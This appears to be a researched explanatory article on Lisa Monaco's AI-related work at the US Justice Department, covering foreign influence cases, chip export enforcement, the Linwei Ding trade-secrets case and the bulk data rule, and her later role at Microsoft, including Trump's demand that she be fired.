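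Two months later, on 4 September, the department acted against "Doppelganger", a Russian campaign that copied the websites of real news organizations and registered addresses such as washingtonpost.pm. The Justice Department seized 32 domains, and the Treasury imposed sanctions on ten people and two entities. The same day, prosecutors charged two RT employees with secretly funding a company in Tennessee that published political videos. About $9.7 million, nearly 90 percent of the company's bank deposits, had come from RT. The company's nearly 2,000 videos had more than 16 million views on YouTube alone, according to the Justice Department's *Two RT Employees Indicted For Covertly Funding And Directing U.S. Company*. Both defendants were at large.

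Monaco described this approach as "actor-driven". Prosecutors did not have to show that a post was false or that AI had written it, which kept the government out of judging political speech. The bot farm and Doppelganger broke sanctions law because sanctioned Russians had used American internet services, and paying for those services was money laundering. Doppelganger also infringed trademarks. When the FBI told social media companies about foreign accounts, it let them decide what to do. In summer 2024, the department published its procedures for sharing such information. In *Deputy Attorney General Lisa Monaco Delivers Remarks*, Monaco (2024) told the American Bar Association that closed processes "breed cynicism and distrust".

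These cases are weaker evidence for her view of AI because AI was central only to the bot farm. In Doppelganger it appears mainly in some of the advertisements, and the RT indictment describes a scheme relying on paid human commentators. The measures also did not stop Russia from trying again. The German Marshall Fund's *DOJ vs. Doppelganger* concluded that American efforts had not deterred foreign adversaries, who kept refining their methods.

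### Did AI change the 2024 elections?

Researchers found plenty of AI-made political content in 2024 but little sign that it decided elections. IVADO's *AI in the Ballot Box* (2025) cites a count of at least 75 cases in Brazil in which local politicians or their supporters used AI to make images, audio or video. Five female candidates were victims of deepfake pornography. The count does not measure the effect on votes, but the deepfakes harmed those women regardless.

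Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 uses of AI in elections around the world in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024). Half were not meant to deceive anyone, such as when campaigns used AI to translate a candidate's speeches. Kapoor and Narayanan also estimated the cost of making the deceptive items without AI, and found that ordinary editing or an actor could usually have produced similar content cheaply. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute in London found no evidence that AI-made disinformation had measurably changed the result of the American presidential election.

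This counts against Monaco's more alarming predictions for 2024, though less than it may seem to. A small effect on millions of votes is very hard to detect, and a fake call in a close local race would barely show up in national data. Her claim that AI makes deception cheaper also does not depend on whether such deception has changed the result of an election yet. Still, she presented AI in her speeches as perhaps the most disruptive new threat to democracy, and the evidence from that year does not support ranking it so high.

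### The units that tracked foreign influence

Most of the federal arrangements behind the 2024 actions ended after the change of administration. In February 2025 Pam Bondi, the new attorney general, disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force, which had passed information to social media companies. In a memo quoted by CyberScoop, she wrote of ending "risks of further weaponization". The memo also limited criminal charges under the foreign-agent registration law to conduct resembling traditional espionage. The RT employees faced a charge under that law, and a similar case would now be harder to bring, although prosecutors could still use money laundering charges.

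Tulsi Gabbard, as director of national intelligence, then broke up the Foreign Malign Influence Center, which analyzed foreign influence operations for the intelligence agencies. Just Security's *What Just Happened?* called it the last federal body dedicated to that work. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps states protect their elections, also shrank. President Trump's 2027 budget would cut its funding by another $700 million and could lead to 900 more layoffs, as Clark and Mannix reported in *This cybersecurity agency is supposed to protect U.S. elections* (2026).

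In earlier elections, CISA ran a war room to exchange information with local officials. It planned to be largely absent from the November 2026 midterms, according to a New York Times report quoted in Political Wire's *CISA Retreats From Election Security Ahead of Midterms* (2026). The Pentagon took on some of the work. In September 2026 its chief, Pete Hegseth, ordered military cyber and intelligence agencies to prioritize election defense, DiMolfetta reported in *Hegseth orders cyber, intelligence agencies to prioritize election defense* (2026). Those agencies can watch and disrupt foreign hackers, but a county clerk who needed to know whether a recording was fake would normally have called a civilian agency. DiMolfetta's *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (2026) found that federal cooperation with states and companies had weakened just as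 AI was making deceptive messages cheaper to produce.

### Keeping AI away from hostile states

Monaco also wanted to stop adversaries from obtaining American AI. In February 2023, at the Chatham House institute in London, she announced the Disruptive Technology Strike Force, which brings together prosecutors, the FBI, Homeland Security investigators and the Commerce Department's export agents. It started with teams in about a dozen metropolitan areas.

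Most of its work relies on export law. The Commerce Department lists products, including advanced AI chips, that companies need a license to send to certain countries. A smuggler typically sets up a front company in a third country, tells the seller that the goods will stay there, and then ships them on. Analysts search trade records and intelligence for signs of this, such as a new company with no customers ordering thousands of chips. The Commerce Department can then cut the buyer off from American suppliers, and prosecutors can charge the people involved. A willful violation carries up to 20 years in prison.

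At Oxford, Monaco said the Strike Force would put AI "at the very top" of its priorities. This changed which cases agents and prosecutors pursued first, but not the law or the list of controlled products. The Strike Force's AI cases usually involve people trying to take the technology, unlike her sentencing policy, which covers criminals who use AI as a tool.

The Strike Force outlasted Monaco's tenure, and in February 2025 the department credited it with work on new charges in an AI case. It is hard to say how much the Strike Force name matters now, because the same prosecutors and export agents would handle these cases without it. Prosecutors have continued to bring such cases. In December 2025 the department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips, which run AI systems. Prosecutors said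 others in the network had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a fake company. In March 2026 prosecutors in New York charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, with conspiring to divert servers containing AI chips to China, but did not charge the company.

Smuggling and export charges depend on rules that a president can change. On the day the department announced the Texas case, Trump said Nvidia could sell H200 chips to approved customers in China. The guilty pleas still made legal sense, because the defendants had lied and had no license. But prosecutors have a harder time persuading a jury or a judge that a shipment gravely endangered the country once the government has agreed to allow similar sales.

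### The case of Linwei Ding

The best-known AI case from Monaco's time was a trade secrets case against Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer. The Department of Justice links to his arrest, alongside the Strike Force's new priority, in its summary of her work on AI. Ding joined Google in 2019 and began uploading confidential files to a personal cloud account in May 2022. The files described Google's custom AI chips and the software that makes thousands of them work together as a supercomputer. While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and founded another, Zhisuan, which proposed to train large AI models.

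Police arrested Ding in March 2024 on four counts of trade secret theft, as Tucker reported in *Former Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese firms* (2024). In February 2025, after Monaco had left, prosecutors expanded the case to seven counts of theft and seven of economic espionage, which requires that the thief intended the theft to benefit a foreign government or knew that it would. In January 2026, after an 11-day trial, the jury took three hours to convict him on all 14 counts, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026).

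On 20 August, less than seven months after the verdict, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the seven espionage counts for lack of evidence that Ding meant to help the Chinese government or knew the theft would do so, Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported. Prosecutors had shown that Ding applied to a talent program sponsored by the Shanghai government and told investors about China's AI policies. That is evidence that he wanted to profit from Chinese policy, but it is weaker evidence that he was working for the state. The judge described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

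The theft counts stood, and each carried a maximum sentence of ten years. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year in prison minus one day, two years of supervised release and about $189,000 in restitution. Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, put the fine at $2,500, but Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) put it at $25,000. Ding is appealing.

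In October the State Department used a 2023 law against the theft of American trade secrets to sanction Zhisuan and four investment entities connected with the case. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) reported that Americans may no longer buy significant amounts of the five entities' shares or bonds. These sanctions do not require proof in a criminal court, so the government could impose them even after its espionage case had failed.

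### The bulk data rule

American data brokers legally sell records of people's movements, illnesses and debts, which hostile states can buy instead of stealing. In February 2024 President Biden signed Executive Order 14117, which told the Justice Department to restrict sales of such data to hostile countries. Monaco said at the time that foreign powers were using bulk data and AI to target Americans. AI can search millions of records for the few that identify, say, an intelligence officer with gambling debts, and the same records can help train AI systems. In August 2024 Monaco added that China wanted social media data to understand public opinion and eventually manipulate it.

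The department finished the rule in December 2024, and it took effect on 8 April 2025. It names six countries of concern: China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. It also covers companies at least half-owned by those countries, and many people who live there or work for them. The rule applies to a transaction if the data involved exceed a threshold, counting all dealings between the same two parties over the previous 12 months.

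| Type of data | The rule applies above |
|---|---|
| Human genomic data | 100 people |
| Other molecular data, such as protein profiles | 1,000 people |
| Biometric identifiers, such as fingerprints | 1,000 people |
| Precise location | 1,000 devices |
| Health data | 10,000 people |
| Financial data | 10,000 people |
| Linked identifiers, such as a name with a device number | 100,000 people |

There is no minimum for certain data about the government, such as location records from listed sensitive sites.

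Above the thresholds, the rule *prohibits* selling or licensing the data to a country of concern or a person covered by the rule. It also prohibits deals that would give them access to bulk genomic and similar data. Hiring a covered vendor or employee, or accepting a covered investor, is usually only *restricted*, which means the deal can go ahead if the American company follows CISA's security requirements. These are meant to keep the covered party from seeing usable data.

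Suppose an American fitness app company sells a Beijing advertising firm the precise location histories of 600 phones in March, which is below the threshold. In September it wants to sell the same firm data from 500 other phones. That would bring the 12-month total to 1,100 phones, so the second sale would be illegal. If the company instead hired the Beijing firm to store all 1,100 histories, the contract would be restricted, and the company could sign it after putting the required security in place.

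Businesses objected to the cost of finding out what data they hold and who ultimately owns their partners. They also complained that data still counts under the rule after a company has encrypted it or removed the names. The department answered that an adversary can often work out whose records they are by combining them with other data, and better AI makes this easier. That answer is strong for location histories, since few people share both a home and a workplace, but less convincing for properly encrypted data when the recipient has no key.

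Privacy advocates have a more basic objection, that the rule does not restrict domestic data sales. A broker can still sell the same location histories to an American buyer. For sales to foreigners outside the six countries, the rule requires a contract forbidding resale to a country of concern, but compliance is hard to check once the data have left the United States. A general privacy law that limited what companies collect would protect people from foreign governments and everyone else, but only Congress could pass one.

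Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 but kept the order behind the data rule. In April 2025 his Justice Department published a compliance guide and said it would not prioritize civil enforcement until 8 July against companies trying in good faith to comply. Since October 2025, companies with restricted deals have also had to run formal compliance programs and commission yearly audits. Willful violations carry up to 20 years in prison, the same maximum as smuggling a controlled chip.

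## What has she done at Microsoft, and why did Trump want her dismissed?

The data rule restricts foreign companies because a hostile government might force them to hand over data they hold. Monaco has had to answer a milder form of the same concern about Microsoft. European governments want to know what the US government could force an American cloud company to do with their data, and whether it could make the company cut off their service.

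Monaco is Microsoft's president of global affairs. Aspen Security Forum's *Lisa Monaco*, a speaker biography, describes the job as leading the company's policy work and its dealings with governments and international organizations. She covers cybersecurity and national security, AI governance, and digital sovereignty (a country's control over the data and computing its government and economy depend on). Her job is to represent the company, while other executives build its AI and security products.

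Accounts differ on when Monaco started at Microsoft. Parameter, a news site, gives May 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Wake Up Call* (2025) said on 2 June that Microsoft "is bringing onboard" Monaco. *Meet Lisa Monaco, the 57-year-old Microsoft executive Trump wants fired* (Smith, 2025) gives July, based on her LinkedIn profile. In August Monaco wrote about her "first 50 days", which fits a July start and rules out May. Most likely, news of the hire came out around the end of May and she began work in July.

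When Microsoft hired Monaco, it also promoted C.J. Mahoney, a trade official in the first Trump administration, to general counsel. GeekWire said the two moves added political influence, and Roach noted reports that the company wanted to work with both parties. Trump soon wanted Monaco dismissed anyway.

### From the clearance list to the demand

Trump had acted against Monaco before Microsoft hired her. On 21 March 2025, in *Memorandum on Rescinding Security Clearances and Access to Classified Information* (Trump, 2025), he told agencies to revoke any active clearances held by 15 named people and the rest of Joe Biden's family. Monaco was third on the list, which also included Biden, Kamala Harris and Hillary Clinton. The only reason he gave was that their access to classified information was no longer in the national interest. He also ended their unescorted access to secure government buildings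 and told agencies to inform any private employer through which one of them held a clearance.

Six months later, on the morning of 26 September, the Fox Business presenter Maria Bartiromo posted on X about Monaco's new job. Trump demanded her dismissal on Truth Social the same day. The day before, the Justice Department had indicted James Comey, the former FBI director and another of Trump's old adversaries.

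Trump called Monaco "a menace to U.S. National Security" and gave his opinion that "Microsoft should immediately terminate the employment of Lisa Monaco". He said her senior position gave her "access to Highly Sensitive Information", which he thought especially dangerous because of Microsoft's large federal contracts. Bloomberg's *Trump Calls for Microsoft to Fire Former Biden Aide Lisa Monaco* (2025) reported that he had long accused her of using her Justice Department post to push investigations of him. He also cited the loss of her clearances and claimed that the government had banned her from federal properties. That overstates the March memorandum, which would still let her into a secure building with an escort.

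Laura Loomer, an activist close to Trump, went further and urged the government to cancel Microsoft's contracts, according to Parameter.

Microsoft declined to comment and, according to The Stack, was still silent the following Monday. Monaco said nothing on LinkedIn either. By contrast, when Trump called that August for Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign on security grounds, the company publicly backed Tan within hours, and Trump praised him after a series of meetings. But Intel also agreed that month to give the government a stake of nearly 10 percent, so its example is a weak argument for responding publicly.

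### A security risk, or political pressure?

A version of Trump's concern is reasonable. Much of the federal government runs on Microsoft's email and cloud services, and an executive responsible for cybersecurity policy may learn of a break-in long before the public does. A president who distrusts that executive could reasonably want officials to deal with someone else.

Firing Monaco would be an extreme way to keep her from sensitive information. The March memorandum had already ended her access to classified material, and Microsoft could send another executive to any sensitive briefing. The company describes her job as policy and diplomacy, and Trump offered no example of her misusing information in it.

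The complaint about investigations has a stronger factual basis. In January 2022 Monaco confirmed on CNN that the department was looking into the false slates of electors who had backed Trump after the 2020 election. That April, in a handwritten note, she advised Attorney General Merrick Garland to approve an FBI investigation into the scheme. She was also in office when a special counsel investigated Trump's handling of classified documents and his attempts to overturn the election, although special counsels work without day-to-day supervision. She maintained that politics had not influenced any of these decisions. Her note shows that she favored investigating, but not that the investigation was improper, and it has little to do with whether she can represent Microsoft in Brussels.

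News organizations mostly treated the demand as retaliation. *Trump Demands Microsoft Fire Ex-Biden Deputy AG Monaco* (Berg, 2025) described an apparent effort "to exact revenge on his perceived political enemies". Politico, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Demands Microsoft Fire Ex-Biden Appointee* (2025), called it part of a "retribution campaign". These are reporters' judgments about motive, but the sequence of events supports them. Trump's March list consisted largely of political opponents and people who had investigated him. He objected to Monaco's access only after a television presenter pointed out her job, which the press had reported months earlier.

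The reference to contracts is the most troubling part. Anyone may call on a company to fire an executive, but Trump leads the government that buys from Microsoft. That same month, the company had agreed to a cloud services deal that could save federal agencies $3.1 billion in a year, and it had good reason to read his post with that business in mind. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held unanimously that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing speech the government dislikes. That precedent would only partly fit this dispute, because Trump objected more to Monaco's work in government than to anything she had said, and he made no explicit threat.

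### She kept the job

Microsoft did not dismiss her. She appeared under the same title at the Paris Peace Forum that autumn, at the United Nations in March 2026 and at the Aspen Security Forum in July. GZERO Media's *How can AI help defend against cyberattacks?* (2026), an interview published on 25 September, one day short of a year after Trump's post, still called her president of Microsoft Global Affairs. She appears to have kept the job into December 2026. There is no public sign that the government cancelled a Microsoft contract because of her.

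Silence therefore worked for Microsoft in the narrow sense that it kept both Monaco and the business. But it may have hurt the company in Europe. Chan (2025), in *Microsoft says it will ‘vigorously’ contest any government orders*, reported that in April 2025 Microsoft promised to "vigorously" contest any government order to halt its European cloud operations, and to put continuity arrangements in place if it started to lose. European customers might have liked to see it contest a presidential demand in public. Still, Microsoft ignored the demand and nothing happened, which is decent evidence that it can withstand some pressure.

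### The revolving door

Another criticism of Monaco, unrelated to Trump, is that she has moved between government and large companies several times. Critics of such moves worry that officials will favor past or future employers.

The question of a conflict of interest first came up in 2021, when Biden nominated Monaco as Deputy Attorney General. As a partner at the law firm O'Melveny & Myers, she had advised Apple, which the Justice Department was then investigating. A coalition of progressive groups opposed her nomination, arguing that this work created a conflict of interest, but the Senate confirmed her. Biden's ethics pledge barred appointees from cases closely connected with former clients for two years. In March 2024, nearly three years into her term, the department sued Apple for monopolizing the smartphone market.

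Leaving government raises a different problem, which is that a former official might use her contacts or inside knowledge for a new employer. The main federal statute puts three limits on someone in Monaco's position:

- She may never try to influence the government on Microsoft's behalf over a specific case, investigation or contract in which she took a substantial personal part.
- Until January 2027, the same ban covers specific matters that were pending under her responsibility during her last year in office. Since the Deputy Attorney General oversees nearly the whole department, that takes in most of its cases from 2024.
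- Until January 2026, she could not lobby the Justice Department for Microsoft on any subject at all.

Biden's pledge would have extended the last limit to two years, but Trump revoked the order behind it on the day she left office.

These rules restrict contact with the US government, so much of Monaco's job falls outside them. She can advise colleagues behind the scenes, as long as she keeps the department's information confidential, and she can negotiate with the German government for Microsoft as freely as anyone else. For example, if in 2024 the department had been investigating a company that Microsoft now wanted to buy, Monaco could not ask a prosecutor this year to close the case. She could still help Microsoft plan how to present the purchase to the European Commission.

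There is no public evidence that she has broken these rules or that she favored Microsoft while in office. The department and Microsoft did work together during her time there, in what was ordinary cooperation against a shared adversary. In October 2024 they seized more than 100 internet domains from hackers linked to Russian intelligence. The department took 41, and Microsoft took the rest through its own lawsuit. A favor would have been worth most on antitrust, but the Federal Trade Commission had taken the lead on Microsoft's AI business, and Monaco had no authority over the commission.

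The remaining concern is a general discomfort that an official who set policy for the technology industry went to work for one of its largest companies within six months. Stricter rules could lengthen the wait, but they would also make it harder to recruit people who understand the industry, and Monaco's own AI program in the department depended on such people.

### What she has said about AI since

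Monaco has continued to describe AI much as she did in government. In her Oxford speech, she called it a double-edged sword. GZERO Media's *Jacinda Ardern and Lisa Monaco on cybersecurity, AI, and protecting democracy* quotes her as saying at the 2025 Paris Peace Forum that "AI is both a tool and a weapon".

At the same forum she said that adversaries were acting "at a speed and scale often fueled by AI" that she had not seen before, according to GZERO Media's *How AI is transforming cybersecurity*. She said half of cyber incidents now involve extortion, including ransomware, in which hackers lock a victim's files and demand payment. Microsoft's threat report that year had put the figure at 52 percent, but only among attacks whose motive was known. Companies had once treated such attacks as a business risk, but she called them "a societal challenge" because patients can die when hackers shut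 down a hospital.

Her proposed remedy has changed with her job. As Deputy Attorney General she talked about longer sentences, seized domains and prosecutors assigned to particular threats. In Paris she asked governments, companies and civil society to "pool our resources, pool our expertise", and called for a coordinated international response. A company can't prosecute anyone, and cooperation was always part of her approach to hacking, so the change reflects the tools available to her more than a change of mind. Pooling information also makes sense because hackers who try a technique on one hospital will often use it on another. But it requires little of the companies that make AI. How far they should be held responsible for what criminals do with their models is a harder question, and an executive at one of them is not well placed to settle it.

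The forum conversations and Monaco's 2026 interview on the role of governments in cyber defense are part of a series that GZERO Media produces in partnership with Microsoft. They are a fair guide to what Monaco wants to say, but they are unlikely to include hard questions about her employer.

She has spent much of her time on digital sovereignty. In September 2025 she posted on LinkedIn about talks in Brussels on "digital resilience, data sovereignty, and responsible innovation", and Microsoft's *Digital Sovereignty in Practice* (2026) announced a public conversation in Berlin in May 2026 between her and John Reyels, a German foreign ministry official. She made her most developed argument on a panel at the UN in March 2026. In GZERO Media's *Could AI deepen global inequality or help close the gap?* (2026), she argued that "people won't use technology that they don't trust", and that international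 tensions had made people doubt whether digital infrastructure was reliable. She wanted models that handle more languages, investment in digital skills, and partnerships between governments and industry to spread AI's benefits to poorer countries.

She also promoted the Trusted Tech Alliance, which Microsoft and 15 other technology companies launched in Munich that February (Microsoft, 2026). Its members commit to transparent governance, secure supply chains and data protection. Monaco said these standards should define trusted technology wherever a company builds it.

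That is quite different from the policies she ran in Washington, under which a company's nationality could be decisive. The data rule covers a firm half-owned by a country of concern however well the firm behaves, because that country's government may be able to compel it. Monaco could answer that Microsoft can fight an order in independent courts in the United States, and that China has no such courts. That is a good answer, but she would be conceding that trust depends on a supplier's home country as well as its conduct. A European official who watched Trump demand her dismissal might also wonder how far to rely on that answer.

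Monaco's reported remarks cover regulation least. Microsoft's strongest recent statement on the subject came from its president, Brad Smith, who complained in July 2026 of "regulation without transparent or complete rules". *Brad Smith* (Stan, 2026) attributes the complaint to two government restrictions. In June the Commerce Department, worried about hacking, used export-control law to withdraw two of Anthropic's AI models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, worldwide. The administration then pressed OpenAI to hold back the general release of GPT-5.6. Both restrictions had eased by the time Smith spoke. He agreed that Washington had been right to act on Fable, but objected to its use of export-control law.

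Smith was speaking for the company, and Monaco may see it differently. But his complaint raises a problem for the view she took at Oxford that governments should apply existing law to AI. The Commerce Department did so with export-control law, which let it stop a model quickly but gave developers very little indication in advance of which models it would stop or how they could get them back.
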